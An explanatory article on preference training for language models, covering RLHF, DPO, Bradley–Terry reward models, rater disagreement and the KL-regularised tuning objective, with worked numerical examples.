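# Preference training for language models: how stated preferences tune behaviour, and what they add

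## What preference training is, and the credit it is given

Preference training is a stage in building a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. People or other language models choose between two answers to the same request, and developers then adjust the model to write more answers of the preferred kind. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler related method, followed in 2023.

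Preference training is usually the third stage of training a language model. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. In instruction tuning, the second stage, it learns to imitate example answers. Everything after pre-training is called "post-training". A common account credits the three stages together for the gains of recent generative AI. Whether preference training deserves a share of that credit depends on what it changes in a model that has already gone through the other two stages.

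### One prompt through the three stages

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

The text for pre-training comes from web pages, books, code and other documents. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. Huyen (2023) reckons that a trillion tokens equals about 15 million books, so the range runs from roughly 75 million to 750 million books. At each position $t$ the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token $x_t$ that came next in the text, and changes the model's parameters $\theta$ (its adjustable numbers) to reduce the loss

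$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The loss depends only on this probability, not on whether the model answers a question.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output gives the correct name and then carries on as a scraped web page might. It begins "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and moves on to an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline under an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. A base model can also follow a request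 with another request instead of an answer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, reproduce an example from early GPT models in which the prompt asked for the moon landing to be explained to a six-year-old, and the output was a request to explain the theory of gravity.

Instruction tuning supplies prompts together with good answers. The loss has the same form as before, but it counts only the tokens of the answer $y^*$ and treats the prompt $x$ as given:

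$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}).$$

SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is another name for this stage. One training example might be the prompt about 2006 followed by a single sentence that names Bush. After thousands of such examples, the model also answers new questions. The effect is clear even in small models. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the same instruction to two versions of Ministral 3 3B, and the base version treats it as text to complete, while the instruction-tuned version responds to it as a question.

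The amounts of data are tiny compared with those used in pre-training. Huyen counts about 14,500 prompts with answers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, whose recipe became standard. Of these, 13,000 came from 40 hired labellers and the rest from customers. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024 with its full recipe, used about a million, most written by other models.

Preference training starts from several answers to one prompt. Suppose that an instruction-tuned model has produced these two for the prompt about 2006 (the pair is invented):

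- Answer A: "George W. Bush was president in 2006. His two terms ran from January 2001 to January 2009."
- Answer B: "The president in 2006 was George W. Bush, who won re-election in 2004 by defeating Al Gore."

A rater prefers A because Bush's opponent in 2004 was John Kerry. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer make up one preference pair. In RLHF, developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts what raters would prefer. They then tune the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. DPO tunes the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how developers can repeat the RLHF cycle, refining the reward model with new human feedback and the updated language model.

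According to Lambert, the InstructGPT paper reports using 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, while Huyen gives the figure as 50,000. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $N$ answers contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs, and 33,000 prompts would give roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million. OpenAI then used 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs.

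Lambert compares the base model's rambling continuation with Tülu 3 405B's reply: "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006," followed by the dates of his two terms. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference training, because Tülu 3 also went through instruction tuning and a later round of training on automatically checked answers. Lambert himself credits instruction tuning with teaching a model to answer reliably in a question-and-answer format, and RLHF with making the answers warm and engaging.

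### Why developers collect comparisons

Instruction tuning already shows a model what good answers look like, so the case for a further stage rests on what examples leave out.

Good examples are expensive to produce. According to Huyen, about 90% of the people who wrote them for InstructGPT had a college degree, and more than a third had a master's. In the Stanford lecture slides *The Post-Training Frontier*, Sharma points out that people write suboptimal answers and that some tasks, such as writing a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper, have no right answer to copy. Judging an answer is easier than writing one because, as Jurafsky and Martin put it, a person needs only an opinion about the end result and no knowledge of how to produce it. That holds better for tone than for facts, since a rater who has forgotten who ran in 2004 will see nothing wrong with answer B.

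Developers could ask people to score answers instead of comparing them, but different people score the same answer differently. In Sharma's example, one rater might give a summary of a news story about an earthquake 4.1, another 6.6 and a third 3.2. OpenAI's labellers both scored answers from 1 to 7 and ranked them, but OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings.

A comparison also includes an answer to avoid. An example for imitation might contain answer A, but it would not show that the model's habit of adding an unneeded and wrong detail, as in B, is a fault. Huyen cites the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who lists this negative feedback among three hypotheses about why RLHF works. Another is that imitation penalises harmless variety. If the prompt asks for an example of a language and the written answer is "Spanish", the loss goes up when the model prefers "Java", although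 that is also acceptable.

Preference training also judges an answer as a whole, whereas the imitation loss adds up token by token and cannot mark one wrong word as worse than another. A rater can reject answer B for its single error, a wrong name, or forgive a clumsy phrase that does no harm. However, the rater's choice comes without a reason. Answer A might have won because it was accurate, because it was tidier, or because the rater read it first, and only a large number of pairs can separate these explanations.

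All of this makes it plausible that comparisons add something, but does not establish how much. Huyen reports that RLHF improves performance significantly over instruction tuning alone, but says she has seen no explanation for the improvement that she finds foolproof.

### Stated and inferred preferences

A rater who is asked to compare answers and picks answer A is stating a preference. Chat products gather the same kind of judgement from their users. Aalto University's *Instruction tuning and RLHF*, a teaching text, gives as examples the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside an answer and the screens that ask users to choose between two answers. Each click can become preference data for later training.

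Other preferences have to be inferred from what people do. A user who regenerates an answer may have disliked it or may want a second version to choose from, and one who leaves the chat may have given up or found what she came for. Records of these actions cost little to collect and come from people who needed the answer, but someone must decide what each action means before it can serve as a label. Votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange fall between stated and inferred preferences. Jurafsky and Martin class them as implicit preferences, with the original post as the prompt and the replies as candidate answers ranked by votes. The voters did express approval, but nobody asked them to compare one reply with another.

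A language model can also supply the judgement, which is called AI feedback. For the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 ranked answers from a range of other models. Lambert notes that much of today's feedback comes from models, despite the "human" in RLHF's name. AI feedback still takes the form of a stated preference, a verdict in reply to a question, but it reflects what people want only indirectly.

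When asked to choose between two answers, people may pick the more pleasing one even though the other would serve them better when they act on it. This possible gap affects how much credit preference training should get.

### From game-playing agents to chatbots

In Lambert's history, the method began in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents in Atari games on people's choices between stretches of play. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019 and settled much of the vocabulary, including the term "reward model". Stiennon and colleagues used it to improve summaries in 2020. OpenAI published InstructGPT in 2022 and late that year released ChatGPT, which it said used the same methods with slight differences in data collection. DPO appeared in May 2023 and caught on late that year, once developers had found a low enough learning rate (the size of each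 adjustment) for models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. The Tülu 3 team coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in autumn 2024, and DeepSeek R1 made the technique popular in 2025.

A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and for code, it runs the tests. Developers need neither raters nor a reward model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the method as a way to improve performance on tasks that require factual correctness. The method works only for qualities a program can check. A program could search an answer to the prompt about 2006 for the name "George W. Bush", but answers A and B would both pass.

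### The three-ingredients account

The claim examined here is that the recent gains in generative AI come from three stages of training: pre-training, instruction tuning and preference training. It has no clear originator, so we treat it as a common account. Huyen comes closest to stating it, writing in 2023 that developers can skip any of the three, but "empirically, combining all these three steps gives the best performance." Zhou (2026), in *The Post-training Process OpenAI Used for ChatGPT*, likewise credits the training pipeline with making ChatGPT such an improvement over GPT-3.

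Many texts list the same stages without saying what each one contributes. Jurafsky and Martin describe three levels of training, and *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025) divides the subject the same way. These texts confirm that the sequence is standard practice, but they are not evidence that each stage matters.

Other explanations of ChatGPT list different ingredients. Wolfe, in *Explaining ChatGPT to Anyone in <20 Minutes*, names the transformer (the neural network design that language models use), pre-training, and alignment, which covers both instruction tuning and preference training. Hazy Research's *Understanding the Ingredients in ChatGPT is Simpler Than You Think* (2023) explains ChatGPT through next-word prediction on a great deal of text and does not mention human preferences. Its author offers this as a simplified model, but it shows how much a writer can explain without preference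 training. Huyen reports that most discussion of ChatGPT's success credited either scale or the move to a natural chat interface. The interface reached the public at the same time as the preference training, so it is hard to separate their effects.

Lambert's list of three is different because it covers only post-training. It consists of instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He credits the preference stage mainly with style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify", and with a smaller gain in capabilities. He also holds that RLHF enabled the success of ChatGPT's release, and that the base model sets most of a finished model's potential. These claims are compatible if success with users and capability are different things. Much of the disagreement over the three-ingredients account is about this distinction. A gain might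 mean that a model can solve problems it could not solve before, or that people can now use abilities the base model already had. Huyen leans towards the second reading when she describes both later stages as unlocking what prompts alone could hardly reach.

Pre-training took 98% of the computing and data resources for InstructGPT, by Huyen's figures, but a small stage of training can still have a large effect. Lambert gives the example of OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its average score on a set of benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 after a revision that changed the post-training and left most of the pre-training alone. This is good evidence for the effect of post-training as a whole, but it doesn't show which part of post-training raised the score.

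### What each kind of evidence can tell

Theory can establish what the training procedure optimises and under which assumptions a score learned from comparisons reflects what raters want. It can also show that a method should fail under given conditions, but it cannot measure how much a real model benefits. Studies of raters test the quality of the labels. If two careful people often disagree about the same pair of responses, or if they reward length and confidence, the labels limit what any algorithm can learn.

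Preference training tunes a model to please raters, so people should prefer the tuned model when they compare it with one that has not had this training. Trials of this kind are therefore easy to over-read. A win shows that the training achieved its direct aim, but it is weaker evidence that the answers are more accurate or more useful a week later.

The fairest way to test how much credit preference training deserves is an experiment that adds, removes or swaps that stage and keeps everything else the same. The result still depends on the base model and the instruction data used, and better examples in the instruction data might shrink the difference that preference training makes. If the stages depend on one another in this way, the credit can't be divided into three fixed shares. Experiments on side effects are also needed, because a stage that raises approval but lowers accuracy has not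 produced a clear gain.

Deployed models and developers' reports show which training methods companies keep paying for. They cover the largest models, which outside researchers can rarely retrain. But companies choose what to publish, and they change several things between releases, so the effect of any one change is hard to isolate.

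## The theory of turning comparisons into a score

Raters only choose between two answers, but the reward model must give a score to any single answer, including answers that no rater has seen. Developers assume a formula that connects scores with choices, then look for the scores that best fit the recorded choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons.

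### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$. The probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Lambert rewrites each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, positive or negative. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(A)}$ gives

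$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}} = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)).$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. A lead of 1.1 gives A a 75% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out one justification for this curve, which comes from the study of consumer and travel choices. It assumes that a rater perceives each answer's score plus a random error and picks the answer that seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability of choosing A is exactly $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$.

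Developers can also test the formula against real raters, who may not behave as it predicts. If A beats B by odds of three to one and B beats C by the same odds, the two score gaps of 1.1 add up to 2.2, so A should beat C by nine to one, or 90% of the time.

### Fitting a reward model

To make a reward model, developers take a language model and replace the layer that gives next-token probabilities with a small layer that outputs a score. The model's internal representation of the text at the last token of the answer is a long list of numbers. The new layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the score $r_\theta(x, y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

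Training uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices most probable. For one pair, with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, that probability is $\sigma(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r))$. The probability of the whole dataset is the product over all pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. The loss is the average over the dataset $D$:

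$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)\right].$$

Suppose the reward model scores the two answers about the president in 2006, giving A 1.9 and B 0.8. The gap is 1.1, so the predicted chance of A winning is 75%. If the rater chose A, the loss is $-\ln 0.75$, or about 0.29. If the rater chose B, it is $-\ln 0.25$, or about 1.39. The slope of the loss is also three times as steep if the rater chose B, so wrong predictions change the model more than right ones.

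Repeated choices give a graded score. If a share $p$ of raters choose A, the average loss for a gap $\Delta$ is $-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$. Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the actual share. If three in four raters choose A, the best gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If all of them choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap is best. According to Lambert, developers usually train on the data only once to avoid fitting it too closely.

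### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 100 to the scores of both answers does not change the probabilities. Zeng and colleagues point out that the data therefore do not determine a unique score unless someone fixes the score of one reference answer. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. If an answer about the presidency scores 1.9 and an answer about tax law scores 0.8, that does not necessarily mean the first answer is better.

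The scores also have no threshold separating right answers from wrong ones. A rater may have to choose between two false answers, such as "John Kerry was president in 2006" and "Al Gore was president in 2006", and the choice becomes a training example like any other. Lambert contrasts this with outcome reward models, for which developers label each answer separately as correct or incorrect and train the model to predict the label.

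The size of a gap between two scores is also easy to mistake for a measure of importance. In the argument from random errors, it measures the difference between two answers relative to the raters' mistakes. A spelling error that leads nearly every rater to reject an answer would produce a large gap, while a wrong drug dose that half of them overlook would produce a small one, even though the wrong dose matters far more.

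In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that raters compare an answer with what the writer could have done instead, rather than judging the answer by itself. On this account, a rater reading half a mathematical solution imagines how it will continue, and may prefer a step that has achieved nothing yet. They built a training method on this idea and report consistent gains on mathematics and preference benchmarks. The gains show that the method is useful, but are only indirect evidence about how raters think.

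### What the fit recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, asked what happens when no set of scores matches the data. They proved that the loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the KL divergence, which measures how far the reward model's predicted probability that one answer beats the other is from the true probability. Pairs that appear more often in the data get more weight. Training therefore aims for the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences. If some Bradley–Terry model fits those preferences exactly, and the reward model is flexible enough to express it, unlimited data will recover the true probabilities.

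A Bradley–Terry model can fit the preferences exactly if, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently from two separate sources. An answer's correct score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the source of chosen answers to its probability under the source of rejected ones. According to the paper, the condition may fail when, for example, someone produces the chosen answer by editing the rejected one. In the paper's simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when a Bradley–Terry model could fit the preferences and 6.6 when it could not.

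With limited data, two more things affect accuracy. One is the margin, the true score gap between two answers, since a small estimation error can reverse a narrow gap. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts:

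| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, which may explain why they transferred less well to general requests. SHP did better despite its smaller margins. Another reward model produced the test labels, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model and not with people.

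### Best-of-N data

Developers often sample $N$ answers to a prompt, have a judge pick the best and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out which score such pairs produce if there is a single true ranking and the judge always finds the top answer. In the simplest version, the rejected answer is a fresh draw from the same language model. The fitted score is

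$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{best}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $P_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the language model writes $y$, $P_{\text{best}}$ is the probability that $y$ comes out as the best of $N$, and $c(x)$ is the arbitrary constant for the prompt. This score puts all answers in the true order.

However, it does not preserve how much better one answer is than another. If each individual answer is rare, the score is roughly $(N-1)\log F$ plus a constant, where $F$ is the share of the model's own answers that $y$ matches or beats. The gap between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the 45th is about 2.1 when $N$ is 4, but 10.4 for the same two answers when $N$ is 16. The score reflects an answer's rank among the model's answers, so the best of a poor set can score as highly as the best of a good one.

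In practice, the rejected answer is usually picked from the same batch as the chosen one, either at random or because it is the worst. The chosen answer then always outranks the rejected one, and no Bradley–Terry model fits exactly. If the scores have a fixed upper limit, the result still provably approaches that of the independent versions as $N$ grows.

A larger $N$ widens the margins but concentrates the comparisons on the top answers, leaving few pairs in the middle of the range, so it is most useful when labels are scarce. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$, but required twice as many generated answers. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, $N = 2$ beat $N = 8$ by up to 10 percentage points, but the UltraFeedback experiments did not show this reversal.

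### When raters disagree

The best-of-N results assume one true ranking, but raters can disagree for lasting reasons that have nothing to do with error. Suppose that three raters rank three answers as follows:

- Rater 1: A, then B, then C
- Rater 2: B, then C, then A
- Rater 3: C, then A, then B

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. Zeng and colleagues state that a score can represent preferences only if they are complete and transitive, meaning that every pair has a winner and the winners never form a cycle. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each rater's own preferences meet both conditions.

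If all pairs appear equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three answers the same score. It therefore predicts a 50% chance for each answer in a pair, when the true majority is 67%. The average loss is 0.69, compared with 0.64 for correct predictions, and more data of the same kind cannot close this gap. A developer who sees three equal scores also cannot tell whether the raters found the answers equally good or disagreed about all of them.

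Pooling raters' comparisons can give the higher score to the answer with less average benefit, even when there are only two answers. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A by 1 unit of benefit and 40% prefer B by 3 units. On average, B is better by $0.4 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$ units. If raters always pick the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons and scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

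This result depends on how consistently people choose. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own benefits as scores, supporters of A choose it 73% of the time, while supporters of B choose B 95% of the time. A then wins about 46% of all comparisons, so B gets the higher score. If raters choose more consistently, with every gap between scores doubled in the formula, A wins 53% and leads again. Raters choose against their own preference more often when they care little, so the frequency of these lapses indicates how strongly they feel.

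### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat disagreement as one case of hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Other cases include the rater's identity and the instructions the rater followed. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

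The authors proved that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average rate of winning against the alternatives. The reason is visible in the fitting condition. When every pair appears equally often, the best fit satisfies, for each answer $a$,

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r(a) - r(b)) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b).$$

The right side is the answer's record of wins. The left side is larger for answers with higher scores, so a better record always means a higher score.

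The Borda count is a well-known voting rule, and its known weaknesses carry over. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, but B has the higher average because it beats C every time. If developers had never sampled C, A would have won. The 60% can also get their way by claiming to like B least:

| Answer | Average win rate, honest rankings | Average win rate if the 60% put B last |
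|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 50% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues draw the same lesson for RLHF, that raters may have a reason to misreport what they prefer.

A better voting rule would not fully solve the problem. The paper also proves that when raters simply pick their favourites, no deterministic method can always recover the order of average benefit from their comparisons. In the 60/40 example, if the minority preferred B by 1 unit instead of 3, A would be better on average, but the recorded choices would be identical. The paper also finds that the fitted score and the average benefit generally give the same order if people's differences amount to the same kind of random variation around every answer.

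Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, extended the analysis to raters who sometimes choose against their own preference. In their model each user's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and a number $\beta$ sets how reliably users pick the answer that benefits them more. They measure a method by its distortion, the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case. If each user makes only one comparison, then even with unlimited users no method can guarantee a distortion below

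$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}.$$

For $\beta = 1$ this is 1.08, a small loss. For $\beta = 5$, where users choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 99% of the time, it is about 2.5. RLHF can do worse, with a distortion of at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, and its distortion can grow exponentially when the tuned model must stay close to its starting point. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis.

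Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average, reaches the theoretical limit. For the three raters whose preferences form a cycle, it would give each answer a third of the time. These figures are all for worst cases, so they do not measure how much benefit a typical chatbot loses.

### Ways of handling disagreement

One reply is to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. In one version of distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit an average score and a spread for each answer, and a wide spread is a sign of hidden context. They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the test prompts, which were written to trick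 a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

The distributional models did worse at first, at 31% and 32%, but improved to 20% and 13% when the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range. The gain therefore came from the cautious rule. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts fell from 68% to 66%, so a developer has to decide whether caution is right for a given use. The researchers compared scores for existing answers and did not tune a chatbot on them.

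Another reply is to serve different groups differently. Training separately for each group works if nobody belongs to two groups, but real groups overlap, and $K$ groups can produce up to $2^K$ combinations. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for training one policy that takes a user's group memberships into account. The method extends the guarantee of Nash learning to every group at once, and the data it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

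They tried it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and other ratings to measure the benefit. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning without groups. This means that the best single mixture of coffees for that group would have given its members 8% more benefit than they received, compared with 28% more without groups. The method requires knowing each user's groups, both in training and in use. If group membership is unrelated to what people like, the limit found by Gölz and colleagues applies again.

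A developer can also keep the single score and say openly that it follows a voting rule. This has some merit, because the Borda count tends to give less weight to extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The rule seems acceptable for choices of tone or layout, where the losing side gives up little, but it is much harder to defend for the Pell Grant. It would also be inaccurate to describe the rule as "the majority decides", since A lost to B in the three-answer example even though 60% of the raters preferred A. To be honest about the score, the developer would have to disclose who the raters were and which answers they compared, because both affect the result.

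## The theory of tuning a model to the score

A reward model only scores answers, so to change what a chatbot writes, developers adjust the language model itself, which researchers call the policy. For a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ gives each possible answer $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. RLHF shifts these probabilities towards answers with high scores. DPO aims for the same result in fewer steps, and researchers can use theory to determine when it succeeds.

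### The objective

RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that the policy writes. Without it, the best policy would be the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from that copy, as measured by the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's own answers. The divergence is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference model rarely writes. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence.

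*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives two reasons for the penalty. First, it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The reward model's scores for unfamiliar text are partly guesses, and training a policy for high scores will favour text whose scores are too high. Second, the penalty preserves variety. Without it, the policy with the highest average score always gives the single top-scoring answer, even if a quarter of raters prefer another. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of the theory, reports that this outcome is called "preference collapse".

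Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the instruction-tuned model has only two answers to the prompt about the president in 2006. It writes B, which gets the 2004 election wrong, 80% of the time, and A 20% of the time. The reward model puts A ahead by 1.1. Only the gap matters, so B can have a score of 0 and A a score of 1.1. Three possible policies then compare as follows:

| Share of answer A | Average score | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
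|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 43% | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 1.10 | 1.61 | −0.51 | 0.94 |

Always writing the better answer is worse than leaving the model alone at $\beta = 1$, but it is by far the best of the three at $\beta = 0.1$.

### The best policy for a given score

The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives step by step. For one prompt, writing out the KL divergence turns the objective into

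$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ changes the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Since $r/\beta = \log e^{r/\beta}$, the two terms then combine into one logarithm:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{w(y)}\right], \qquad w(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

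The weight $w(y)$ is the reference model's probability for an answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. The weights do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total $Z(x)$ fixes that and defines a new policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

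The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

In the example, with $\beta = 1$, answer B keeps its weight of 0.8, while A's weight becomes $0.2 \times e^{1.1} = 0.60$. The total is 1.40, so A's share rises from 0.20 to $0.60/1.40$, or 0.43. At $\beta = 0.5$ the multiplier is $e^{2.2}$, about 9, and A's share is 0.69. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is $e^{11}$, about 60,000, and the policy almost never writes B.

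The solution is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} \cdot e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}.$$

The comparisons don't determine the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, but this does no harm here because the constant cancels. The size of the gap between two answers' scores does matter. The same two answers can be 2.1 apart in best-of-4 data and 10.4 apart in best-of-16 data, and at $\beta = 1$ these gaps multiply the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by 8 and by about 33,000. A developer who changes how the pairs are made may therefore have to choose $\beta$ again.

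The formula also bears on whether preference training can add abilities or only bring out those the model already has. It multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. But language models normally give every string of tokens some tiny probability. An answer that the reference model would write once in a million attempts needs a score $13.8\beta$ higher than every other answer's to reach even odds, which is only 1.4 higher at $\beta = 0.1$. So in theory preference training can make a very rare answer common, but in practice this depends on whether the answer ever comes up in training.

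### One step of reinforcement learning

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are $10^{500}$ answers of 100 tokens. Picking tokens is also a series of discrete choices, so developers cannot simply differentiate the score of an answer with respect to the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning approaches the solution by trial and error. A single step, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it, goes roughly like this for the example:

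1. The policy writes several answers to the prompt, say B, B, A and B.
2. The reward model scores them 0, 0, 1.1 and 0. The training program subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ from each score. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so this penalty is zero at first.
3. The program compares each result with a baseline, here the average of 0.275. The difference is the answer's advantage: +0.825 for A and −0.275 for each B.
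4. The program changes the parameters $\theta$ to make A more likely and B less likely, in proportion to the advantages:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

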